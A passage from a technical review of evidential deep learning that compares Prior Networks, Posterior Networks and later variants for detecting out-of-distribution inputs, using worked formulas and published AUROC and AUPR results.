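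The new distribution also changes the output when there is almost no evidence. Yoon and Kim interpret the output as a Bayesian posterior whose prior depends on the input and is learned from data, instead of being fixed and flat. As all the αₖ approach 0, the mixture concentrates in the corners, with weights q. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty, the summed variance of the class probabilities, then approaches 1 − Σₖ qₖ². For three classes this is 0.67 if q is uniform, but only 0.04 if q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), compared with 0.17 for the flat Dirichlet. Since q is itself a softmax output, it can be overconfident on an unfamiliar image, and the measured epistemic uncertainty would then be low despite the lack of evidence.

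Their histograms for the digit experiment look much better than the original network's, with uncertainty lowest for clean digits, higher for ambiguous ones and highest for clothing. In later tests by Tang and colleagues, the method distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 80.4% for the original loss. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 87.3%, compared with 82.6%.

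### Extending the penalty and capping the evidence

Tang and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that the original penalty harms uncertainty estimates, but they respond in the opposite way, by extending the penalty to the correct class. They derive the new loss from variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by optimisation.

They also replace the last layer of the network. Each class has a learned prototype vector rₖ, and the evidence depends on the angle between it and the image's feature vector h:

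eₖ = softplus(γ × (cos(h, rₖ) − m)),

where γ and m are learned numbers. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no input can receive more evidence for a class than softplus(γ(1 − m)). Suppose that γ = 10, m = 0.5 and there are ten classes. A feature vector that points exactly at one prototype and is perpendicular to the others gives a total evidence of 5.1 and a vacuity of 0.66. One that is perpendicular to all ten gives a vacuity of 0.99.

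Of these revisions, the cap most clearly constrains outputs away from the training data. Lengthening a feature vector no longer adds evidence, which rules out the unlimited growth along rays possible in ReLU networks. But an unfamiliar image whose features point towards a prototype still receives as much evidence as a familiar one.

The penalty can also make predictions on familiar inputs very uncertain. For ten classes and an image whose label is certain, the loss with a penalty weight of 0.1 is lowest at an evidence of about 5, a vacuity of about 0.66. With a weight of 0.5, it is lowest at an evidence of only about 0.35, a vacuity of 0.97. Tang and colleagues give a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in one place and a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for all datasets in another. With a weight of 0.5, the ideal outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images would be almost the same, although a ranking score could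 still separate them.

Their detection results are strong. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 93.6%, compared with 90.9% for the method of Chen and colleagues and 85.2% for Fisher weighting. For blood cell images against three other kinds of medical image, the original evidential network did worse than chance, with AUROCs between 15% and 43%, while the new method scored between 72% and 77%.

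Removing the penalty from Tang and colleagues' method reduced the AUROC against SVHN to 81.5%, and removing the cosine layer reduced it to 82.5%. With both removed, the AUROC was 33.3%, and the network classified only 66.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Yet Chen and colleagues achieved an accuracy of 90.2% and good detection scores with essentially the same loss, the averaged squared error without a penalty. They used a different architecture and trained for 200 passes through the data, whereas Tang and colleagues trained for 30. The two papers' conflicting conclusions about the penalty may therefore result largely from how they trained their networks.

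### What the papers report about unfamiliar inputs

A ranking score can improve while OOD predictions become sharper, so it matters whether anyone measured the predictions themselves.

| Revision | Measured size of OOD uncertainty or evidence | Constraint away from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Yu | Average vacuity of 0.755 on SVHN | None |
| *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* | None; AUROC only | None |
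| Deng and colleagues | Ranking scores only, in the later comparisons by Chen and Tang | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Average evidence of 302 over the OOD datasets | None |
| Yoon and Kim | Histograms of epistemic uncertainty for clothing images | Limit on how fast logits change |
| Tang and colleagues | Average uncertainty of 0.58 on altered driving scenes | Cap on the evidence for each class |

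For the driving scenes, Tang and colleagues added artificial rain or fog to 1,000 photographs. With the new method, average uncertainty rose from 0.41 on normal scenes to 0.58 on the altered ones. It rose from 0.23 to 0.26 with Chen and colleagues' method, and from 0.25 to 0.31 with Yoon and Kim's. A foggy road still contains familiar objects, so a completely flat prediction would be wrong. In this test, the new method responded more strongly to the change, but it was also much less certain about normal scenes.

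### Replies to the theoretical critics

Bengs, Jürgens, Shen and their colleagues had argued that evidential losses cannot teach a network how uncertain to be. Deng and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues as a further reason to revise the original loss. Pandey, Choi and Yu describe their work as "orthogonal" to the criticism because they study how evidential networks train rather than whether the resulting uncertainty is reliable. Tang and colleagues do not cite the critics.

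None of this answers the central objection, because every revised loss still compares one prediction with one label.

Yoon and Kim come closest to an empirical reply. They report that their network's epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, which Shen and colleagues did not find in earlier evidential networks. But the first theorem of Bengs and colleagues also applies to this mixture. The loss has no penalty, so it is still lowest at a point mass, even with the extra term for q. The fall in uncertainty must therefore come from something other than the minimum of the loss, such as spectral normalisation or training that stops before reaching that minimum.

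## The view that networks must be trained on out-of-distribution examples

All the losses described so far train a network only on familiar inputs. Malinin and Gales argue that for predictions to be flat on unfamiliar inputs, training has to include such inputs, with the flat Dirichlet as their target. Ulmer and colleagues call methods of this kind OOD-dependent. The main objection to these methods is that no set of examples can represent everything a network has not seen.

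### A loss with sharp and flat targets

Malinin and Gales start from Bayesian methods, in which many plausible networks should agree near the training data and disagree far from it. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, they argue that this is hard to guarantee for networks with tens of millions of weights, because it depends on a suitable prior over the weights and a good approximation to the posterior. They therefore train a single network to output the desired Dirichlets directly. A general form of their loss is

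L = E_in[KL(T_y ‖ Q_x)] + γ × E_out[KL(flat ‖ Q_x)].

Q_x is the Dirichlet that the network predicts for input x, and T_y is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner for label y. E_in averages over the labelled training examples, E_out averages over OOD examples, and γ is the weight of the OOD part.

In the simplest version, T_y has a parameter of 1 + β for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, where β is chosen by hand. With three classes and β = 100, the target is (101, 1, 1). If the network gives this confident output on an OOD example, the example contributes a loss of 141 to the OOD average, whereas a flat output contributes zero. Training still minimises an average loss, but flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs now lower that average.

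Choosing the OOD examples is difficult because nobody knows the true distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales suggest either generating points at the edge of the training data or using another dataset, and they tried both. According to the appendix of *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, they generated the OOD examples for handwritten digits with factor analysis, a simple generative model that builds each image from 50 random numbers. They increased the variance of those numbers to push the images towards the edge of the digit data. They used CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD examples for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 as those for CIFAR-10.

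### The original results

The 2018 results were much better than those of an ordinary classifier. The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 test images from four kinds of unfamiliar image. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Prior Network, entropy of the mean | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
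| SVHN | 90.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| LSUN | 91.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.7% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

The Prior Network was trained on other CIFAR-100 images, so its result in the first row is unsurprising. However, it also separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, even though its training data included no images of house numbers.

The entropy of the mean did nearly as well as differential entropy in every row, so these results show that OOD examples help but hardly test whether the Dirichlet adds anything to the class probabilities. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* attributes the small difference to the datasets, whose classes are easy to tell apart. Malinin and Gales therefore also ran the test on noisy digits, where differential entropy still worked (99.8%) but mutual information did not (22.3%). The failure of mutual information is probably due to a flaw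 in how the loss treats overlapping classes.

### Averaging the targets or averaging their parameters

Malinin and Gales identified the flaw themselves in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019). The KL divergence is not symmetric, and they had used it in the wrong direction. The forward divergence KL(T ‖ Q) is large when the prediction Q gives little density to vectors that are likely under the target T, whereas the reverse divergence KL(Q ‖ T) is large when Q puts density where T has little.

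The direction matters because copies of the same input can have different labels. Suppose there are two classes, β is 100, and half the copies of a familiar input are labelled as the first class. The target is then Dir(101, 1) for those copies and Dir(1, 101) for the rest.

With the forward divergence, minimising the average loss fits a single Dirichlet to an equal mixture of the two targets, which has a peak at each end. A Dirichlet can peak at both ends only if both its parameters are below 1. The best fit is about Dir(0.21, 0.21), with a precision of 0.42.

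With the reverse divergence, the average loss equals, up to a constant, the divergence from a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. Here both averages are (101 + 1)/2 = 51, so the optimum is Dir(51, 51), with a precision of 102. Its density is sharply peaked at the centre, which is the correct shape for overlapping classes.

| Output | Intended for | Standard deviation of each class probability | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
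|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(51, 51), reverse | overlapping classes | 0.05 | 0.005 | −1.59 |
| Dir(0.21, 0.21), forward | overlapping classes | 0.42 | 0.46 | −1.92 |
| Dir(1, 1) | an OOD input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0 |

Under the forward loss, the familiar input has more than twice the mutual information of a flat prediction, so mutual information ranks it as less familiar than an OOD input. Differential entropy still ranks the two correctly, because a density concentrated at the ends has low differential entropy. Strong noise makes many digits ambiguous in this way, which is consistent with both results on the noisy digits.

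The forward loss also distorts the class probabilities. If 90% of the labels are the first class, the optimum of the forward loss gives that class a probability of only about 77%, whereas the optimum of the reverse loss, Dir(91, 11), gives it 89%.

Malinin and Gales compared the two losses on three overlapping clusters of artificial points, with OOD examples in a thin shell around them. With the forward loss, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With the reverse loss, it was low throughout the training region and high outside.

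On photographs, the forward loss also reduced accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7% with the forward loss, 7.5% with the reverse loss and 8.0% for an ordinary classifier. (The 2018 network had an error rate of 8.5%, but only with an ordinary cross-entropy term added to the loss.) On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 28.1% with the reverse loss and 30.4% for the ordinary classifier. Malinin and Gales reported no CIFAR-100 result for the forward loss. The reverse loss also improved detection, raising the AUROC of mutual information from 91.6% to 95.7% for CIFAR-10 against LSUN.

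### What the OOD examples determine

On familiar inputs, the reverse loss has the same optimum as belief matching with λ = 1/β. This part of the loss therefore does not train the network to be less certain where it has fewer labels, so any such training has to come from the OOD examples.

The averaging rule for the reverse divergence also gives the optimum where the two sources overlap. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities with which the training source and the OOD source produce the input x, and let ηₖ(x) be the true probability of class k. The optimal parameters are

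αₖ(x) = 1 + r(x) × β × ηₖ(x), where r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + γ × p_out(x)).

For three classes, β = 100 and γ = 1, an input that is four times as common in the training source as in the OOD source has r = 0.8 and a precision of 83. An input that is 99 times as common in the OOD source as in the training source has r = 0.01 and a precision of 4, close to the flat Dirichlet's 3. Malinin and Gales describe this gradual change at the boundary and its dependence on γ.

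A Prior Network therefore learns a ratio between two densities. If the OOD examples are photographs of animals and furniture, the network learns to distinguish its in-distribution images from those photographs. An input that neither source produces, such as an X-ray, has zero density under both, so the ratio is undefined. The loss leaves the output for that input undetermined, just as it does without OOD examples.

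### Pushing the parameters below 1

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, accept the need for OOD examples but reject the flat target. They argue that even the reverse loss gives similar outputs for unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous familiar ones, because it divides β among the overlapping classes. For example, Dir(0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and Dir(34, 34, 34) have the same precision, but the second, which divides it evenly among three classes, has about twelve times the mutual information.

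This example overstates the problem, because the optimum of the reverse loss gives the wrong classes a parameter of 1 rather than 0.01. The mutual information is about 0.008 for Dir(101, 1, 1) and 0.010 when the same β is split evenly between the three classes. Both are far below the flat Dirichlet's 0.265.

Their measurements are more convincing. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the reverse loss, precision alone distinguished misclassified test images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 88.7%, even though in theory precision should be the same for all familiar images. This is possibly because ambiguous CIFAR-10 images look more like the CIFAR-100 images used as OOD examples, which would lower r(x).

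To widen the gap, Nandy and colleagues train the mean and the precision with separate terms. With exponential outputs and logits zₖ, their losses for a familiar example and an OOD example are

L_in = −ln(α_y/α₀) − (λ_in/K) × Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ),

L_out = −(1/K) × Σₖ ln(αₖ/α₀) − (λ_out/K) × Σₖ sigmoid(zₖ).

The cross-entropy in L_out makes the class probabilities more uniform. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 as the logit z grows. Nandy and colleagues first considered using the precision instead of the sigmoid, but precision grows exponentially with the logits, so it would outweigh the cross-entropy, and in practice training failed numerically.

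A positive λ_in raises the logits on familiar images, and a negative λ_out lowers them on OOD images. Ideally the OOD logits fall to about −5, which makes each concentration parameter exp(−5) ≈ 0.007. The predicted Dirichlet for an unfamiliar image then has sharp peaks in the corners of the simplex, so its mutual information is high.

Such an output is easy to detect but far from flat, and it reverses the usual meaning of differential entropy. For CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC was 99.0% with mutual information and 6.0% with differential entropy.

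The improvement comes only partly from the parameters below 1. The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD examples. Outlier exposure trains an ordinary classifier to give uniform class probabilities on OOD images, without using a Dirichlet distribution.

| Method | Score | AUROC against Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | highest class probability | 68.8% |
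| Outlier exposure | highest class probability | 89.5% |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | mutual information | 83.8% |
| Nandy and colleagues, positive λ_out | mutual information | 92.2% |
| Nandy and colleagues, negative λ_out | mutual information | 94.5% |

With a positive λ_out, the parameters on OOD images stay at 1 or above, and this version achieves most of the gain over the reverse loss. Outlier exposure also beat the reverse-KL Prior Network, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the OOD examples rather than from predicting a Dirichlet.

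### Inputs that the examples do not cover

Charpentier and colleagues, who proposed Posterior Networks as an alternative, object to the whole approach:

- In practice, people may have no OOD data to train on, since unfamiliar inputs are by definition unlikely to turn up.
- The set of possible unfamiliar inputs is infinitely large, so no list of examples can describe it.
- On inputs outside both training sets, the network can output any parameters at all. The total evidence it assigns over all possible inputs has no upper limit, so it can far exceed the number of labels the network has seen.
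- Nothing in the network prevents parameters below 1, which they call degenerate. Nandy and colleagues, writing in the same year, aim for exactly this on OOD inputs.

Using uniform random noise as the OOD source might seem to answer the second objection. Uniform noise can produce any image, so p_out(x) is always positive, and r(x) is zero for every image that the training source cannot produce. A perfect network trained on unlimited noise would therefore give flat predictions on all of those images.

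Real training sets are far too small for this. There are about 10^1888 possible 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels, and almost every random sample of them looks like static. A network can fit these samples by learning to recognise static, in which case the loss does not constrain its output for a photograph of a shoe.

Charpentier and colleagues tested this case by training a reverse-KL Prior Network on the MNIST digits, with uniform noise as the OOD examples. They gave its next-to-last layer only two units so that they could map the uncertainty. The network was confident in regions of the map far from any digit, and its confidence grew with distance. However, each point on the map is a combination of two features, and perhaps no real image produces the distant combinations.

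They also tested Prior Networks on real images, using precision as the score. The table gives the AUPR for distinguishing digits from Japanese characters and from pictures of clothing. In the unscaled versions, pixel values range from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1.

| OOD training examples | Characters | Clothing | Unscaled characters | Unscaled clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 53.8% | 72.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
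| Clothing | 78.1% | 100.0% | 9.1% | 87.5% |

Training on clothing let the network detect other pictures of clothing perfectly, but it helped much less with characters. Neither network could detect the unscaled characters, whose pixel values are 255 times larger. Multiplying every pixel by 255 moves an image far along a ray from the origin, where the precision of a ReLU network can grow without limit, and training on OOD examples did not prevent that growth.

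These tests support the third objection, but they are not a fair measure of what Prior Networks can do. Noise is a poor choice of OOD examples, and Malinin and Gales had used real photographs for their harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, the reverse-KL network of Charpentier and colleagues classified only 64.8% of test images correctly, whereas Malinin and Gales had achieved 92.5% with a similar architecture. Charpentier and colleagues withheld the OOD test data from training for fairness, but their OOD test images for CIFAR-10 came from SVHN, so they could still have trained on CIFAR-100.

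### Batch normalisation

Shen and colleagues noticed that later attempts to reproduce Prior Networks gave much worse detection results than the original papers. When they trained a reverse-KL network on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to detect SVHN inputs, it had an AUROC of 72.6%, compared with the original 98.2%.

They traced the discrepancy to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of training images. They trained reverse-KL Prior Networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD examples, in two standard architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet, each with and without batch normalisation. Removing these layers improved OOD detection.

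Shen and colleagues do not explain the effect. It may arise because batch normalisation makes an image's features depend on the other images in its batch during training, but uses fixed averages at test time. A network could then learn to separate familiar from OOD images using batch statistics that are not available later.

Whatever the cause, the ablation weakens some of the evidence against Prior Networks, because a poor result may be due to the architecture rather than the OOD examples. It also makes the method harder to recommend because, as Shen and colleagues point out, large models usually rely on batch normalisation, so removing it is not always practical.

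### The reply that better examples would help

Malinin and Gales had already encountered the coverage problem in their own experiments. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD examples. Its AUROC was 100.0% against LSUN and 84.8% against SVHN, but only 57.8% against CIFAR-10, barely better than chance. An ensemble of five ordinary classifiers, trained without OOD examples, scored 76.5% against CIFAR-10.

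They attribute this failure to the classifier and the OOD examples rather than to the loss. They argue that a more accurate classifier would better recognise familiar inputs, and that a more suitable OOD dataset would contrast more clearly with those inputs.

The formula for r(x) supports this view up to a point, since the network can only learn the contrast that its training examples contain. A well-chosen dataset also need not include every kind of unfamiliar input, as the SVHN result for the CIFAR-10 network shows. But choosing it well requires some idea of which inputs the network will receive later, and the problem is already much easier when people know that. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the perfect score on LSUN did not reveal the failure on CIFAR-10.

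The other option is to generate the examples. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) cites work by Sensoy and others (2020) and Hu and others (2021) that uses generative models to create synthetic OOD inputs. Nandy and colleagues prefer real images, which they consider more practical and effective than artificial ones.

Generated examples can surround the training data closely, like the thin shell in the experiment with artificial points. This is appealing because predictions that are flat just outside the data might stay flat further out.

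A flat prediction at the shell does not guarantee flat predictions further out. Suppose that a network with exponential outputs has logits of (4.6, 0, 0) at the edge of the data and (0, 0, 0) at the shell. If the logits continue in a straight line, they reach (−4.6, 0, 0) as far beyond the shell as the edge of the data is inside it, and the Dirichlet parameters there are (0.01, 1, 1). The network then gives the first class almost no probability, despite having had no training examples in that region. The logits could also bend at the shell and rise again, which would make the network confident further out without changing the training loss.

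## The view that evidence should come from a density model

A Prior Network can output any concentration parameters for an input that its training examples do not cover. Charpentier and colleagues object to this freedom, though their main objection is to the need for OOD examples. In the Bayesian label count, N labels provide exactly N units of evidence to distribute across inputs, which Charpentier and colleagues call a "certainty budget". A network that outputs its evidence directly has no such budget, because raising the evidence for one input need not lower it for any other.

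Posterior Network computes evidence from probability densities. A density must integrate to 1, so placing more of it near the training data leaves less elsewhere. If this works, the network gives flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs without training on out-of-distribution examples.

### From an image to a count

The network computes its Dirichlet in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network, maps the input x to a short list of numbers z = f(x), the latent features.
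2. For each class c, a density model gives the density p(z | c) at that point of the latent space.
3. The evidence for class c is N_c × p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples in the class.
4. Adding the flat prior gives the concentration parameter, α_c = 1 + N_c × p(z | c).

The density models are normalising flows. A flow uses an invertible function g to reshape a simple density p₀, usually a standard normal distribution:

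p(z) = p₀(g(z)) × |det g′(z)|.

The last factor measures how much g stretches the space around z, and it keeps the total probability at 1. In one dimension, g(z) = 2z makes the normal curve half as wide and raises its peak from 0.40 to 0.80. Flows used in practice chain several functions with learned parameters. Charpentier and colleagues mostly use radial flows, which stretch or squeeze space around a learned point and have only 80 parameters per class.

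Suppose there are three classes with N_c = 1,000 training examples each. A familiar image falls where the first class has a density of 0.5 and the other two have a density near zero. Its evidence for the first class is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500, and the output is Dir(501, 1, 1), with a vacuity of 0.006. An unfamiliar image falls where the density of the first class is 0.000001. Its evidence for that class is 0.001, and the output is Dir(1.001, 1, 1), which is almost exactly flat.

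In a two-dimensional latent space, a density of 0.5 can cover an area of at most 2, because a density integrates to 1. If the first class has that density over an area of 2, it has no evidence left for any other point.

One could also fit the density directly to the pixels, without an encoder. Charpentier and colleagues decided against this because it takes a lot of computation and is unreliable in high dimensions. They cite earlier work in which Glow, a flow trained on raw images, could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. Instead, they train the encoder and the flows together, using the uncertain cross-entropy with a very small penalty.

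### What the budget limits

A density is probability per unit of volume, so N_c × p(z | c) is roughly the number of training examples that a region of volume 1 would contain if the density throughout it were the same as at z. This number depends on how the encoder scales its features. If a class of 1,000 images forms a round normal cluster in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence at its centre is 159. If the encoder shrinks the cluster to a standard deviation of 0.1, the evidence at its centre is 15,915, far more than the 1,000 labels.

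The loss rewards such packing. By the theorem of Shen and colleagues, the best total evidence for a familiar input is 1/λ, or 100,000 at the λ of 0.00001 that Posterior Networks use. (Charpentier and colleagues add batch normalisation after the encoder, which fixes the overall spread of the features but not the tightness of each cluster.)

Fixing the total probability at 1 also does not determine where any surplus goes. With N_c = 5,000, evidence of 100,000 requires a density of 20. If the encoder packs the class into an area of 0.01, this density takes only a fifth of the probability, and the loss does not depend on where in the latent space the rest lies.

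### The 2020 results

Charpentier and colleagues tested the Posterior Network on four kinds of unfamiliar input: classes left out of training, images from other datasets, images with unscaled pixel values, and CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. For the left-out classes, they withheld two of the 11 motor conditions in Sensorless Drive, a dataset of electrical measurements. On the corrupted photographs, the Posterior Network's confidence fell more with severity than that of the other networks. The table gives the AUPR on the other inputs, with precision as the score, and compares the Posterior Network with a weak baseline, the reverse-KL Prior Network trained on uniform noise.

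| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Posterior Network | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | two withheld classes | 88.7% | 38.1% |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| MNIST | clothing | 97.2% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 77.7% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | unscaled house numbers | 99.3% | 24.8% |

An ensemble of ordinary networks scored 50.6% on the withheld motor conditions, so the first result is impressive even without the comparison with the Prior Network. When Charpentier and colleagues removed the flows, the score on those conditions fell from 88.7% to 31.2%. But accuracy also fell, from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of the density.

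The results on photographs are less favourable. With each of four encoder architectures, the highest class probability detected house numbers better than precision did, scoring 72.2% against 57.7% for a simple convolutional encoder. The class probabilities also depend on the evidence, since low evidence pulls them towards uniform.

### The Natural Posterior Network and its guarantee

One flow per class becomes expensive when there are many classes. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, use a single density for all classes and a separate output for the class probabilities. If q_c(z) is the predicted probability of class c, the parameters are

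α_c = 1 + N_H × p(z) × q_c(z).

The evidence must still add up to the budget, N_H, but N_H is no longer the number of training examples. Densities become very small in high dimensions. A standard normal distribution peaks at 0.16 in two dimensions and at 0.0000004 in 16. Charpentier and colleagues therefore scale the budget with the number of latent features, H, and choose among three formulas by grid search. For H = 16, these give budgets of about 3,000, 9 million and 620 million, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in total.

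They also fit the flow to the encoder's features by maximum likelihood before and after the joint training. This addresses surplus probability, because maximum likelihood favours putting all the probability where the training features are.

The 2021 paper proves that the evidence vanishes far from the data. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The encoder is a ReLU network, so within each of finitely many regions it has the form f(x) = Vx + a.
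- The rows of each matrix V are linearly independent, so no latent feature merely repeats a combination of the others.
- The density has bounded derivatives, so it cannot have infinitely steep spikes.

Then, for almost every input x, the density at f(t·x) tends to zero as t tends to infinity, so the evidence also tends to zero and the output tends to the flat Dirichlet.

As in the earlier argument about rays, the input t·x eventually stays in one region as t grows, and the latent point t·Vx + a then moves along a straight line. Unless Vx is zero, which happens only for exceptional x, the point moves infinitely far away. A density with bounded slope must approach zero along this line. Otherwise it would keep returning to some fixed height, each return would contribute at least a fixed amount of probability, and the total would exceed 1.

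This is the opposite of what Hein and colleagues found for ordinary ReLU classifiers. The feature growth that gives a softmax classifier high confidence here moves the input out of the region that has evidence. This effect comes from the architecture, so it holds regardless of the training loss.

However, the theorem covers only inputs multiplied by an ever larger factor. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the evidence had its largest advantage over an ensemble on the inputs closest to that case, images with unscaled pixels, where its AUPR was 94.9% compared with 89.2%. On photographs of celebrities, it was 76.9% against 74.2%, and on house numbers the ensemble did better, with 82.5% against 77.8%.

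### Feature collapse

The main objection is that the density model limits the total evidence over the latent space, not over the space of images. The evidence depends on an image only through its latent features z. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to the same point as a familiar one, a failure called feature collapse, both receive the same Dirichlet, however accurate the density model is.

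Some collapse is unavoidable when the encoder compresses its input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with 16 latent features there are at least 3,056 independent directions in which a small change to the image leaves z unchanged. Eliminating these directions would require at least as many latent features as pixel values, although the appendix to *Natural Posterior Network* argues that independent rows are enough.

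Empirical risk minimisation does not train the encoder to keep the differences that would reveal an unfamiliar image. A network that distinguishes only zeros from ones could use a single feature, such as the width of the drawn shape. A letter O as wide as a zero would then receive as much evidence as the zero.

Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their network will probably not detect a change of colour if the task is to classify shapes. They consider this task-dependent definition of "unfamiliar" reasonable in practice. It is defensible if the only concern is whether the usual rule for classifying shapes still applies, but a new kind of object can also share the features that the task uses.

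To look for collapse directly, Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with only two latent features, so that they could plot the whole latent space, and measured uncertainty by differential entropy. The density model worked as intended, with uncertainty low where the training features lay and high elsewhere. But the network mapped the OOD inputs to the same region as the familiar ones, so it could not tell them apart.

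The 2020 paper contains a similar map for handwritten digits, which Charpentier and colleagues offer as evidence that the network is uncertain in the right places. The map shows the uncertainty at each latent point and the positions of the digits, but not the positions of unfamiliar images.

Two latent features is an unusually tight limit, and one plot cannot show how much overlap remains with 6 or 16. But the experiment does explain why the two density-based networks did well on the artificial points in the plane, where the encoder had little to discard. It also explains why they had no clear advantage over belief matching when Shen and colleagues compared them on photographs.

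### Encoders that preserve distance

One remedy is to stop the encoder from moving distant inputs close together. Ideally, there would be two positive constants a and b such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖.

The upper limit stops small changes to an image from moving its features far. The lower limit prevents collapse.

Spectral normalisation gives only the upper limit, because it restricts how much the encoder can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. An encoder that maps every image to the same point satisfies it. The lower limit needs something more, such as residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, then x + g(x) preserves at least half of every distance. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since eight such blocks might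 preserve only 0.4% of the original distance. It also cannot hold for all inputs once the encoder reduces the number of dimensions.

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combine spectral normalisation with a density that they fit after training. They first train a network with exponential outputs and the original evidential loss. They then fit one normal distribution per class to the training features. For a new image, they take the logarithm of the density and rescale it so that the least typical training image scores 0 and the most typical scores 1, cutting off anything outside this range. The resulting number s multiplies the logits:

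α_k = exp(s × z_k),

where z_k is the logit for class k.

For logits of (6, −2, −2), the precision is about 404 at s = 1 and 21 at s = 0.5. At s = 0, every parameter is exp(0) = 1, so the output is exactly flat. Any image whose features are less typical than those of every training image therefore gets a flat prediction. This property is much stronger than one that holds only in the limit at infinity, but it applies to features rather than to the images themselves, and it makes the cut-off depend on a single training image. One very odd or mislabelled photograph can lower the cut-off so far that many unfamiliar images are above it.

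Yoon and Kim prove that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data in feature space, and that this extends to distance between inputs if the encoder consists of residual blocks. Their CIFAR-10 experiments use VGG-16, which has no residual blocks, so the result about distance between inputs does not apply to them.

With precision as the score, the AUPR for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 85.5%, compared with 77.7% for the Posterior Network and 79.1% for the original evidential loss. Against CIFAR-100 it was 88.2%, compared with 82.1% and 84.2%. The gain was smaller on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which stay close to the training data. With the highest class probability as the score, the AUPR there was 57.9%, compared with 56.4% for an ordinary classifier.

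Other recent evidence suggests that features can be too compact for this purpose. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without a loss that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The detector measures distances to the classes in feature space and combines them with other scores. Adding the loss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This drop fits the collapse argument, but it is small, and the classifiers were not Dirichlet networks. The detector's final stage had also been trained on house numbers, one of the three kinds of OOD image in the test.

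### Training the density separately

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, attribute the Posterior Network's weaker results to its use of class densities over learned latent features. They instead train an ordinary classifier and separately fit a single density model for all classes. With n training examples, the parameters are

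α_k(x) = 1 + n × p(x) × q_k(x),

where p(x) is the density and q_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k. They prove that the Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities as n grows if both estimates are consistent. This is the behaviour that a fixed penalty on each example prevents.

For MNIST, they fitted a flow directly to the pixels, so no encoder could discard the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC for distinguishing MNIST digits from Japanese characters was 99.97%, compared with 96.0% for a Posterior Network. For CIFAR-10, they fitted normal distributions to 640 features of the trained classifier, so feature collapse is possible again.

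Carlotti and colleagues also measured how far the OOD predictions were from uniform. Their score is the sum, over the ten classes, of the squared difference between the mean prediction and 10%. It is 0 for a uniform prediction and 0.90 for a completely certain one. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | Distance from uniform, CIFAR-100 | Distance from uniform, SVHN |
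|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss | 75.9% | 75.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Posterior Network | 76.9% | 77.6% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Yoon and Kim | 83.2% | 86.1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Carlotti and colleagues | 90.0% | 96.6% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 90.7% | 96.3% | 0.52 | 0.42 |

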